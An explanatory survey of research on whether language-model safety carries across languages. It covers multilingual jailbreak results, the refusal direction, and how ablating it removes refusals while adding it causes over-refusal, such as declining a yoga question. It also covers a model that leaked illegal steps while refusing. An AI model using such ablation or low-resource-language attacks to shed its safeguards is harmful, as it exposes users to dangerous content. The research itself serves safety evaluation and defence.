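# Inheriting AI Safety Through Shared Representations or Training It in Each Domain

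## What it means for a model to inherit safety

Developers train large language models to behave safely before release, and most of that training takes place in English chat. People then use these models in Swahili or Khmer, with images, or as agents that operate software tools. Each of these settings is a domain, and a model may behave differently in each. A model inherits safety when it behaves safely in a domain where it had no safety training, because the behaviour carried over from a domain where it did have such training or from another model that had it.

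Safety does not always carry over from one language to another. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three small open models the same harmful requests in 23 languages. One of the models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, refused 89.5% of them in English but 22.9% in Swahili. Kenyan testers described similar failures in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes. In one case, a model refused a Swahili request for illegal instructions, but its response gave some of the steps before mentioning that they were illegal.

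Commercial models have improved since researchers first noticed the problem. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that a single translated request now mostly fails to bypass their safeguards, while attacks spread over several turns still work. Those attacks also work in English, so language only partly explains their success. The improvement is uneven. In *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test in seven African languages, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused harmful prompts little more than half as often as in English.

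Researchers disagree about how to make a model safe across languages and other domains. Some expect most of the safety learned in one language to transfer to others without further intervention, through the internal representations the languages share. Others want to deliberately make those representations more similar. A third group thinks developers have to train safe behaviour in every domain they care about.

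### Refusal is narrower than values

Nearly all the evidence in this debate concerns whether a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers send a model a list of such requests, label the responses, and report either a refusal rate or an attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model answers.

A model's values, in the sense most people care about, cover much more, including how it advises a user who is about to make a bad decision and how it handles private data while running an errand. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticizes multilingual benchmarks for treating safety as a yes-or-no matter of refusal, which misses cases where a model goes along with a user's dangerous premise. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) find three uses of "AI safety" in the literature: the handling of harmful content,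 resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safety training), and the conduct of models that act through tools. They point to a carefully made Swahili test of fraud and data leakage by agents. A developer could conclude from its results that someone had checked Swahili safety, even though the test has no bearing on hate speech or self-harm.

Even refusal is hard to measure. A model that fails to understand a Yorùbá prompt may give an irrelevant reply, which is harmless but doesn't show that its safety training worked. Akinode's team therefore added a third label, deflection, for such replies. The refusal rate of OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 fell from 56.3% in English to 17.8% in the African languages, and deflections made up the difference. Its attack success rate was almost the same in English (39.9%) and in the African languages (38.1%), so anyone looking at that rate alone would have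 concluded that its English safety had carried over. Counting refusals can also mislead, because in the government institutes' exercise, models answering in Malay sometimes refused outright and then did what the prompt asked.

### How developers train safety, and why mostly in English

Behavioural training works on a model's outputs and has two common forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests with good responses and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. In preference optimisation, the developer marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better, and training raises its probability relative to the other. One widely used version, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on these pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a separate reward model to people's judgements, then trains the language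 model to score well on it.

Neither method depends on English, but most of the available safety data is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively English. Onuoha and her co-authors audited safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French, and they warn that a collection advertised as 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain only a few hundred prompts in a particular language, all machine-translated and checked by a single annotator. They found no native-language data on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

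Some obstacles are practical. When Akinode's team needed harmful prompts in Yorùbá, Google Translate did not reliably keep the language's diacritics, and proprietary language models often refused to handle the material because of their safety training. The team used a smaller open model and had human translators correct the results.

Researchers usually sort languages by their share of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages often used as training data. Aziz and colleagues count a language as high-resource above 1% of the archive and low-resource below 0.1%. Swahili is low-resource by that rule, but Onuoha's audit places it in the middle because it has more curated datasets than its share of the web would suggest.

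### Activations and the harmfulness direction

Whether safety can carry over depends on how the model processes a prompt. A language model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds another vector to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at a given layer, called an activation, is the model's representation of the input at that point. If an English request and its Swahili translation produce similar activations, whatever the model learned to do with the first may also apply to the second.

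Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple way to locate the part of the activation that bears on refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. With h(x) for the activation of prompt x at a chosen layer and token, and μ for the average over a group of prompts, the calculation is:

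```
d    = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)
v    = d / ‖d‖
s(x) = h(x) · v
```

The vector v is the harmfulness direction, scaled to length 1. The score s(x) is the projection of a prompt's activation onto v, or how far the activation lies along v. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (4, 3) and a harmless average of (1, −1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average then scores 4.8, the harmless average scores −0.2, and a new prompt with activation (2, 1) scores 2.0, between the two.

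The same vector can serve as a tool for changing what the model does:

```
add:     h′ = h + λv
remove:  h′ = h − (h · v)v
```

Adding the direction moves every prompt toward the harmful side by λ. Removing it sets the score to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so the prompt at (2, 1) moves to (0.8, −0.6). Arditi's team tried both on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added the direction, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed it at every layer, Meta's Llama-3 8B wrote a defamatory article about a US president that it had previously refused to write.

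These interventions are stronger evidence than a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test what information the activations contain. A probe can show that a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts even if the model doesn't use that difference. If changing the activations along the direction changes the model's behaviour, then the direction affects that behaviour.

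Many papers call the same vector the refusal direction, so the name needs some care. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and few harmless ones, so a difference of averages mixes the model's encoding of harm with its preparation to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the two separately in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between them. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at a right angle, so the two were nearly unrelated. A model could in principle recognize that a Swahili request is harmful and still not refuse it.

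### Two meanings of alignment

"Alignment" has two senses in this literature, sometimes within one paper. AI safety researchers mostly use it to mean making a model act on human values or intentions. Representation alignment, a purely geometric property, means that two inputs, domains or models produce similar internal vectors for the same meaning.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) use "alignment" to mean both geometric similarity and safety in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They compared literal translations of harmful prompts with versions that native speakers had rewritten to suit local culture. For each set, they took the average difference between its representations and those of harmless prompts in the same language. The two differences had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more, so the sets were well aligned geometrically, yet in most cases both kept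 less than a tenth of the English refusal signal. Aligned representations can only spread safe behaviour that the model has already learned somewhere. A model with no safety training might represent a request for a poison recipe identically in every language and supply the recipe in all of them.

### The routes, and what each one costs

The most studied route is cross-lingual transfer, in which the developer trains in one language and relies on the model's shared internals for the others. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several models only on English pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, and toxicity fell across 17 languages. They measured the toxicity of open-ended continuations, and theirs is one of the few studies that don't rely on refusal as the measure. They note that earlier work found only limited transfer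 for refusing malicious instructions, so success on one safety task is weak evidence about another.

For their larger models, Li's team trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. A developer could train an adapter for safety in English chat and keep using it when the model works in another language or with images. People sometimes call this adapter tying, but the term has no settled literature. It can be defined as using one adapter across several domains, or constraining the adapters of several domains to share weights or stay close to one another.

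Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's responses, so behaviour can pass between models that share no weights. In self-distillation, the model is its own teacher. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which the model trains on questions in ten languages with no outside supervision of the answers.

Merging works on the weights themselves. Subtracting a model's weights before a round of training from its weights afterwards gives a task vector, τ, and a developer can add several task vectors to the starting weights θ₀:

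```
θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂
```

When both λs are one half, this is a plain average of two models. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why both models should be fine-tuned from the same base model. Two networks trained separately may store the same feature in different places, so averaging their weights blends unrelated parts. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep their features where they were.

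Direct training does not rely on shared representations, though it can reuse English material. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) starts from a small set of harmful English prompts and expands it into culturally adapted versions in 60 languages, each paired with a closely matched harmless prompt so that the model does not simply learn to refuse more. According to the paper, multilingual safety also benefits from cross-lingual transfer and strong English training, so a developer can combine these with direct training.

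| Route | What is shared | Data needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-lingual transfer | One model's weights and representations | Safety examples in one language; 24,576 English pairs for Li and colleagues | One training run; about a day for their 7–8 billion-parameter models |
| Shared or tied adapter | One set of added weights, or several linked sets | Safety examples in at least one domain | Training a small share of the weights; under 2% for Li and colleagues |
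| Distillation | The teacher's outputs | Prompts for the student, usually without human-written answers | Generating the teacher's outputs and training the student |
| Merging | Weights descended from one starting model | None beyond what the source models used | Arithmetic on weights, with no further training |
| Direct training | Nothing has to be shared | Harmful and harmless examples in every domain | Writing, translating and checking data, then training on all of it |

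### What "for free" can mean

The attraction of inheritance is that safety in a new domain might come for free, and that phrase can refer to three different savings.

Inheriting safety can mean that a model needs no new safety labels. Self-distillation comes close, because nobody has to write or grade answers in each language. It still requires questions and another round of training. The questions in the self-distillation study came from a benchmark that professionals had translated and proofread twice.

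Inheriting safety can mean that a model needs no new training. Aziz and colleagues call their method training-free because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier judges each prompt while the model runs, and the method then adds or removes the harmfulness direction. But the best version uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language to set the classifier's threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts in low-resource languages averaged 26.6 percentage points before any intervention. The method reduced the gap to 19.0 points with only high-resource data and increased it to 41.5 points with the target-language examples.

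In the most ambitious sense, inheriting safety means no new testing is needed, so a developer checks a model in English and assumes the result holds elsewhere. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) shows how that can go wrong. Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe response to 75 harmful English prompts, which would have reassured a developer who stopped there. The same prompts in five other languages produced 35 unsafe responses out of 375. The whole test ran on a laptop in about two hours, so the time and equipment it needs are a poor excuse for skipping it. Trustworthy results would take more work, because a machine classifier labelled the responses and no Yorùbá speaker, for instance, verified the Yorùbá responses it marked unsafe. When the government institutes compared an automated judge with human annotators, the two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of ten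 languages.

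## The case that shared representations already carry safety across languages

On the first view, a developer who trains safety well in one language has trained it in every language the model understands. Suppose a multilingual model produces much the same activations partway through its layers for English and Swahili requests with the same meaning. A rule learned in English, such as refusing requests for poison recipes, would then depend on those activations rather than on the English words, so it should apply in Swahili too.

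### Where the languages meet

There is good evidence that languages converge inside a model. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes a test that finds the five nearest neighbours of a sentence and of its translation among the model's representations, then counts how many they share. In Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, the overlap between English and other languages peaked in the middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which early and late layers are mostly specific to one language and middle layers mix them. This convergence doesn't require English, since a small model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese also developed shared representations in its middle layers.

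However, similarity alone can be misleading. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found that close to 60% of neurons in the middle layers responded largely the same way to Finnish and English text. But Finnish sentences also moved closer to random English sentences in those layers, so some of the apparent agreement arose because all the model's representations were packed into a small region.

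*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2026) reports a stronger test, in which the researchers changed the model's activations. In their example, a model translates the word for "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian, and the researchers average its activations. They then insert the average while the model is translating "skirt" from Estonian to French. If the model produces the French word for "mill", the inserted activations must have carried the concept without tying it to any of the languages they came from. Across 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this worked early in training and for most language pairs. How well a language connected to the shared space depended on its share of the training data. The model largely failed to translate Swahili and Welsh words even without intervention, since its training data included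 neither language.

Larger models may also share more of their representations across languages. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its internal features between languages as a smaller model did. If that trend continues, the view that safety carries across languages should become more accurate as models improve. But shared concepts, such as smallness, don't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful prompts equally often in every language. The later Claude Haiku 4.5 refused them in African languages little more than half as often as in English.

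### Training against toxicity in English alone

The claim that safety itself carries over goes back to the 2024 toxicity experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained six models on their English pairs with direct preference optimisation, then gave each model prompts in 17 languages. Professionals had translated or written these prompts to provoke toxic continuations. The team sampled 25 short continuations per prompt and counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, rated it above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages.

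| Model | What they trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | All weights | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | All weights | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Adapter | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Adapter | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Adapter | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | Adapter | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because they were trained with adapters. When the team trained BLOOM 1.7B with and without adapters, the adapter version stayed more toxic. After training, the models' continuations were somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure, and those of most of the larger models were less varied. Some of the lost fluency may be an artefact, because a polite continuation of an abusive sentence is less predictable than an abusive one. The team checked general ability only in BLOOM 7.1B, where it held up on tests in four languages.

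To find out why English training worked elsewhere, Li's team looked at individual neurons in mGPT. Each layer contains a block of them, and each neuron j has an input vector kⱼ and an output vector wⱼ:

```
aⱼ(x)  = σ(kⱼ · x)        how strongly neuron j responds to activation x
output = Σⱼ aⱼ(x) wⱼ      what the block adds to the residual stream
```

Here σ is a fixed function that lets strong matches through and mostly suppresses the rest. The input vector determines which text activates the neuron, and the output vector determines which words then become more likely.

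The team trained a probe to recognize toxic English comments and, from the model's 196,608 neurons, picked the 100 whose output vectors aligned most closely with the probe's direction. Of these, 36 responded when the model continued toxic English prompts. Several were multilingual in both input and output. Toxic prompts in many languages activated them, and one raised the probability of sexual words in English, Malay, Arabic and Russian. Turning down all 36 reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning up four of them made the model continue "I want to" with obscenities in Chinese, French and Spanish. After the English-only training, the 36 neurons were less active in every language.

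This shows that a few shared neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but it doesn't show that training works mainly through them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested that second claim by taking models from before the training and setting only their toxic neurons to their post-training activations. That reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. The paper defines toxic neurons slightly differently, but the gap is large enough that most of the effect probably comes from parts of the network outside the 36 neurons.

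Li and colleagues could also predict which languages would benefit, which may be the more useful finding. They took 200 toxic prompts in English and in each of the other languages. For each non-English prompt, they found the English prompt with the most similar representation and checked whether it was the translation. Toxicity fell more in languages with higher accuracy on this task, called bilingual sentence retrieval, with a correlation of 0.73 in mGPT and between 0.59 and 0.78 in three other models.

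Spanish, Dutch, German and other western European languages did best in mGPT. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech did worst, and they also had the least training text of the 17 languages. That is what the shared-representation account predicts. But languages close to English also tend to share its script and many of its words, so a correlation across these 17 can't show that similar representations caused the transfer.

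The experiment covers only high- and mid-resource languages, because Perspective API supports no others. It is good evidence that English training reduces toxicity in languages such as Spanish and Korean, but it did not test languages such as Yorùbá and Khmer, where the retrieval result gives reason to expect a smaller reduction.

### Switching refusal on and off

A year later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, asked whether refusal has a common mechanism too. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and used the refusal direction as their tool. The procedure had three steps:

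1. **Extract the direction in one language.** They repeated the calculation that Arditi's team had used, a difference of averages, at each layer and at several token positions, which gave many candidates. They kept the one whose removal most reduced refusals on a separate set of prompts, and discarded any that disturbed the model's other behaviour too much.
2. **Remove or add it in another language.** They removed the direction at every layer and token, or added it at a single layer.
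3. **Measure refusal.** They gave the model 572 harmful prompts in the second language, translated its responses into English, and had a classifier called WildGuard judge whether it had refused.

Without any intervention, Google's Gemma 2 9B had an attack success rate of 0.4% in English, 7.9% in Korean and 56.6% in Yorùbá. Llama 3.1 8B had higher rates of 1.9%, 29.2% and 82.9%.

Removing the English direction raised the attack success rate in every language and model tested. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, bringing the rate close to 90% or higher across the other languages. Adding a direction lowered the rate. With the English direction added, Gemma answered none of the harmful prompts in most languages, and its attack success rate in Yorùbá fell by about half, to 28%.

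The directions from different languages transfer because they are nearly parallel. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were most similar around layer 12 of 32, within the middle layers where representations of different languages converge.

The directions agree closely across languages, but the model's refusals don't. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in each language. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.23 for Chinese. A harmful request in German therefore produces a weaker signal in the right direction. The score is only a rough guide, since Yorùbá got 0.32, higher than German, in a model that answered most harmful Yorùbá prompts.

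In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) found a similar imbalance when they compared Llama 2 7B with its safety-trained chat version. They projected each model's activations onto two dimensions and measured how much of the variation separated toxic from non-toxic sentences. With training, that share rose by 60 percentage points in English, 27 in German, 20 in Hindi and 10 in Chinese. Safety training had affected the other languages too, but less than half as much as English.

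Yorùbá is the exception to the claim of universality. A direction extracted from Yorùbá prompts transferred poorly to most other languages, perhaps because the model rarely refuses in Yorùbá, leaving little to extract. Yorùbá was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, has since found that adding the English direction only partly restores refusal in Bashkir and Tajik.

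### A permanent edit in English and Arabic

Adding a direction while the model runs requires access to its activations every time someone uses it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, built the same push into the weights. They extracted a direction v from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, then edited every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

```
W′  = W + α v w̄ᵀ
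W′x = Wx + α (w̄ · x) v
```

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the edit. The second line shows that, for an input x, the new output is the original output Wx plus a step along v. The size of the step depends on w̄ · x, which is the average of the numbers in Wx. For example, if the original output is (2, 4), whose average is 3, then with α = 0.1 and v = (0.6, 0.8) the new output is (2.18, 4.24). The edit is called rank-one because every change it makes to the output lies along a single direction.

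The team extracted one direction from English prompts and another from their Arabic translations. They applied each direction to three models and tested the models in both languages. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each model refused.

| Model | Tested in | Unedited | English direction | Arabic direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 79.5% | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Arabic | 71.8% | 86.7% | 84.7% |
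| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 95.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arabic | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Yi 6B | English | 81.3% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Yi 6B | Arabic | 34.6% | 77.8% | 50.9% |

Each direction helped in the other language every time. Qwen adds little evidence because it already refused nearly everything. In Yi, the English direction raised Arabic refusals by 43 points, while the Arabic direction raised them by only 16. If each language had its own refusal mechanism, the Arabic direction should have worked better in Arabic. The result fits a single mechanism that is easier to locate in the language where the model refuses more reliably. The same paper reports gains from moving a direction between two Qwen models, so the method may also work across models.

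Still, the test was small, covering two languages and only harmful prompts. The edit reduced most models' compliance with harmless English requests only slightly, but the smallest model's compliance fell by 7.2 points. The bilingual comparison has no equivalent figure for Arabic, so part of Yi's improvement there could come from refusing more requests of every kind.

### A mechanism that needs a push

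These experiments show that the models have a common mechanism for refusal, and that someone with access to the activations or weights can strengthen or weaken it in many languages at once. Because the experiments manipulate the mechanism directly, they don't show that a harmful prompt in another language will trigger it.

It is particularly easy to read too much into the addition experiments. Wang's team added the refusal direction to every prompt but measured the effect only on harmful ones. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on that test, and Arditi's team had already shown that the same kind of push makes a model refuse harmless requests, such as one to discuss yoga. A safe model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones without that push, so that it refuses only the harmful ones.

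There is also some doubt about whether refusal is determined in the layers where languages overlap most. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied the same versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that Wang's team used for its main comparisons. They broke the activations into thousands of simpler features and looked for those that best predicted whether a response would be harmful. Languages shared these features most in the middle layers, but the features predicted the response best in the late layers. In Llama and Qwen, the late-layer safety features were also entangled with features that mark the prompt's language, while in Gemma the two were largely separate. A model could therefore represent a request similarly in two languages and still handle it differently a few layers later, and how likely this is seems to depend on the model.

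The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wang's team compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared prompts that led to harmful responses with prompts that didn't. A model may identify what a request is about well before it determines how to respond.

The toxicity experiment is the oldest evidence for this view but still the strongest, because it tested whether training in English carried over to other languages with no further intervention. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports a comparable result for models that handle images as well as text. Training on English safety data alone made these models safer in four languages that the training had not covered. However, the method updates only a chosen set of neurons that serve safety across languages, which researchers must first find. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) describes finding them by identifying the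 neurons that affect refusal in each language separately and keeping those that also appear on the English list. This requires data in the other languages, so it involves more than training in English and relying on transfer.

### The economic argument

The practical case for relying on shared representations is that training safety separately in each language doesn't scale. The world has about 7,000 languages, and most safety data is in English. Li and colleagues used 24,576 preference pairs in one language. Collecting as many in each of the 100 most widely spoken languages would take about 2.5 million. Native speakers would have to write or check them, including on topics such as self-harm, for which Onuoha's audit found no native Hausa or Swahili data. Some of that work would have to be repeated whenever the developer's safety policy changed. Inheritance needs one good dataset, and any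 improvement to it benefits every language that the model connects well to English.

The weakness of this argument is that inheritance saves the most work in the languages where transfer is least reliable. A language with little safety data usually has little training text overall, so the model connects it poorly to the shared space. German speakers could probably rely on inherited safety, but a developer could also collect German safety data easily. For Tajik, that data is hard to collect and inheritance works badly. Verma and Bharadwaj start from the same shortage of non-English data and conclude that models need fine-tuning in specific languages.

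As a compromise, a developer could use sentence retrieval to estimate which languages will inherit safety, then spend the data budget on the rest. The estimate requires two hundred translated sentences, which cost far less than thousands of preference pairs. So far, Li's team has shown that retrieval predicts drops in toxicity among fairly well-resourced languages. It is an open question whether it also predicts refusals in the languages where a developer would most need the estimate.

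## The case for aligning the representations on purpose

On the second view, languages do share a safety mechanism, but the connection between them is too weak by default. A developer should therefore strengthen it by training the model to represent a Swahili request more like the same request in English.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, measured how well safety training in English carries over to other languages without that help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on English preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), then had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade its responses to 180 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. The share of safe responses rose from 93.3% to 99.4% in English and from 53.3% to 70.6% in Bengali, but only from 6.1% to 7.2% in Swahili. Smaller models in the same family gained more. The ten-language average rose by 16 percentage points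 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10 for the 3-billion model and 7 for the 7-billion model. Three models are weak evidence, but the trend goes against the hope that larger models will inherit safety more easily.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* attributes the failures to the model's representations, which separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly in low-resource languages than in English. Wang's team found something similar for German and Chinese. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) found a related pattern in individual neurons. For each language, they listed the neurons that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. The lists for high-resource languages overlapped considerably, while those for low-resource languages overlapped less, with English and with one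 another. Turning up the English neurons made the model safer in several languages, but by varying amounts. Liang's team thinks the low overlap explains this, because turning up English neurons can't correct a language that relies on different ones.

### Pushing translations onto one line

Bu's team added a second term, the multilingual consistency loss, to the training loss. During training, the model processes a harmful prompt in English and its translations into nine other languages. For each version, the method takes the final-layer activation at the prompt's last token, applies a small learned linear map, and scales the result to length 1, which gives one vector per language. If the vectors all lie along one line, the model represents the prompt in much the same way in every language.

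The method checks this by placing the vectors side by side in a matrix Z and computing its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₘ, where m is the number of languages. The first value measures how much of the vectors lies along their best common line, and the others measure the rest. Because every vector has length 1, the squares of the singular values add up to m, so the first can grow only if the others shrink.

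```
Z        = [z₁, z₂, …, zₘ]
L(cons)  = −log [ exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ) ]
L(total) = L(safety) + λ L(cons)
```

Here τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes large singular values from small ones, and λ sets the weight of the new term. For two languages whose vectors have a cosine similarity of c ≥ 0, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). With τ = 0.2, the loss is 0.69 for vectors at a right angle (singular values 1 and 1), 0.07 for a similarity of 0.5 (1.22 and 0.71), and almost zero for identical vectors (1.41 and 0).

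The safety term is ordinary preference training on English responses. For other languages, such as Kurdish, the method uses only translated prompts, so nobody has to write or translate responses. The team used 2,835 English examples and translated the prompts with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of safe responses from Qwen2.5-7B. MPO, one of the comparison methods, trains on responses in several languages. It uses the gap between good and bad responses in a language the model handles well as the target for the gap in the others.

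| Language | Before training | English DPO | MPO | English DPO with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 77.2% | 95.0% |
| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 92.8% |
| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 42.8% | 97.2% |
| Average of ten | 59.6% | 66.4% | 65.5% | 95.9% |

The Swahili row probably overstates the problem and therefore the improvement. The team also tested the models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts whose translations native speakers had checked. After MPO training, Qwen gave safe responses to only 4.4% of the Swahili prompts in the first test, but its attack success rate on MultiJail's Swahili prompts was 0.3%. Different grading methods may explain much of this gap. On the first test, GPT-4o scored responses from 0 to 10 and took helpfulness into account. On MultiJail, it could mark an incoherent or irrelevant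 response as invalid, so a muddled Swahili reply didn't have to count as unsafe.

On MultiJail the consistency loss still did best, by a smaller margin. Across five of the languages used in training, the attack success rate against Qwen averaged 0.7% with the consistency loss, compared with 10.5% after English DPO and 4.2% after MPO. In Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese, which were not in the training prompts, the consistency loss brought the average down from 8.1% to 0.5%, although English DPO alone had lowered it to 3.6%.

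Like Wang's addition experiments, these safety tests use only harmful prompts, so they would miss a rise in refusals of harmless ones. This is of some concern because Bu and colleagues report that in low-resource languages the trained model often answers in English, and that it blocks harmful requests partly because of uncertainty about what they mean. Multiple-choice tests of general knowledge gave mixed results. Qwen's average accuracy across 14 non-English languages fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Google's Gemma 2 9B improved from 49.3% to 54.6%.

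Aligning the languages more strongly worsened the trade-off between safety and multilingual accuracy. Replacing the loss with one that directly maximised the similarity of every pair of languages raised Qwen's safe responses to 98.1% but lowered its multilingual accuracy to 45.9%. Applying the loss at the final layer gave high safety but reduced multilingual accuracy, while applying it somewhat earlier improved accuracy but made the model somewhat less safe. This fits the evidence that the representations of different languages converge in the middle layers and separate again towards the end.

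### Attaching safety to the layer organised by meaning

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, leave the languages' representations where they are and look for the layer where they already agree. Their method, language-agnostic semantic alignment, has three stages:

1. **Find the layer.** The researchers run the same set of queries through the model in several languages. At each layer they compute two silhouette scores, one with the activations grouped by meaning and one with them grouped by language. They choose the layer where the first score exceeds the second by the most.
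2. **Train a classifier on it.** With the model's weights frozen, they train a small network to label prompts as harmful or harmless from the activations at that layer. The examples are in English, Chinese and Korean.
3. **Train the model to use the result.** When the classifier flags a prompt, the system inserts a short text before the response, which notes that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse it in the user's language. The researchers fine-tune the model to respond accordingly.

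The first two stages have simple objectives:

```
layer = argmax over l of [ S(meaning, l) − S(language, l) ]
loss  = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]
```

In the second line, p is the classifier's estimated probability that a prompt is harmful, and y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The chosen layer was the 14th of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and the 19th of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. In all seven models studied, the chosen layer was between 44% and 68% of the way through the network.

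LASA is thus partly a content filter that reads the model's own activations. The classifier's ability to recognise harm is what carries over to Swahili, and the inserted text then prompts the model to refuse.

The researchers compared LASA with several forms of behavioural training on the same three languages. KTO labels each response as good or bad on its own. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning. None of the methods used safety data in Swahili, so the comparison tests how well safety transfers but doesn't show how well direct training in Swahili would have worked. The table gives attack success rates. The ten-language figures average two benchmarks, MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

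| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, ten languages | Qwen2.5 7B, ten languages | Qwen, Swahili, MultiJail | Qwen, Swahili, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.7% | 18.8% | 56% | 86% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% | 8.9% | 51% | 67% |
| KTO | 4.4% | 10.7% | 57% | 73% |
| ORPO | 4.7% | 7.0% | 45% | 56% |
| MPO | 6.5% | 11.4% | 46% | 72% |
| LASA | 2.8% | 4.1% | 13% | 25% |

The headline fall from 24.7% to 2.8% in Llama is large mostly because the starting point was weak. KTO also cut the rate, to 4.4%. LASA stands out in Swahili, because behavioural training in English, Chinese and Korean left Qwen answering about half of MultiJail's harmful Swahili prompts. It has no such advantage in Bengali on HarmBench, where ORPO did slightly better in both models.

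The choice of layer seems to matter. Training the classifier on Llama's final layer gave an average attack success rate of 8.0%, worse than KTO's. The classifier also depends on how well the model understands the language. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, its accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's Swahili score on general-knowledge questions, steeply at first and then more slowly. Improving a model's Swahili may therefore make its Swahili responses somewhat safer.

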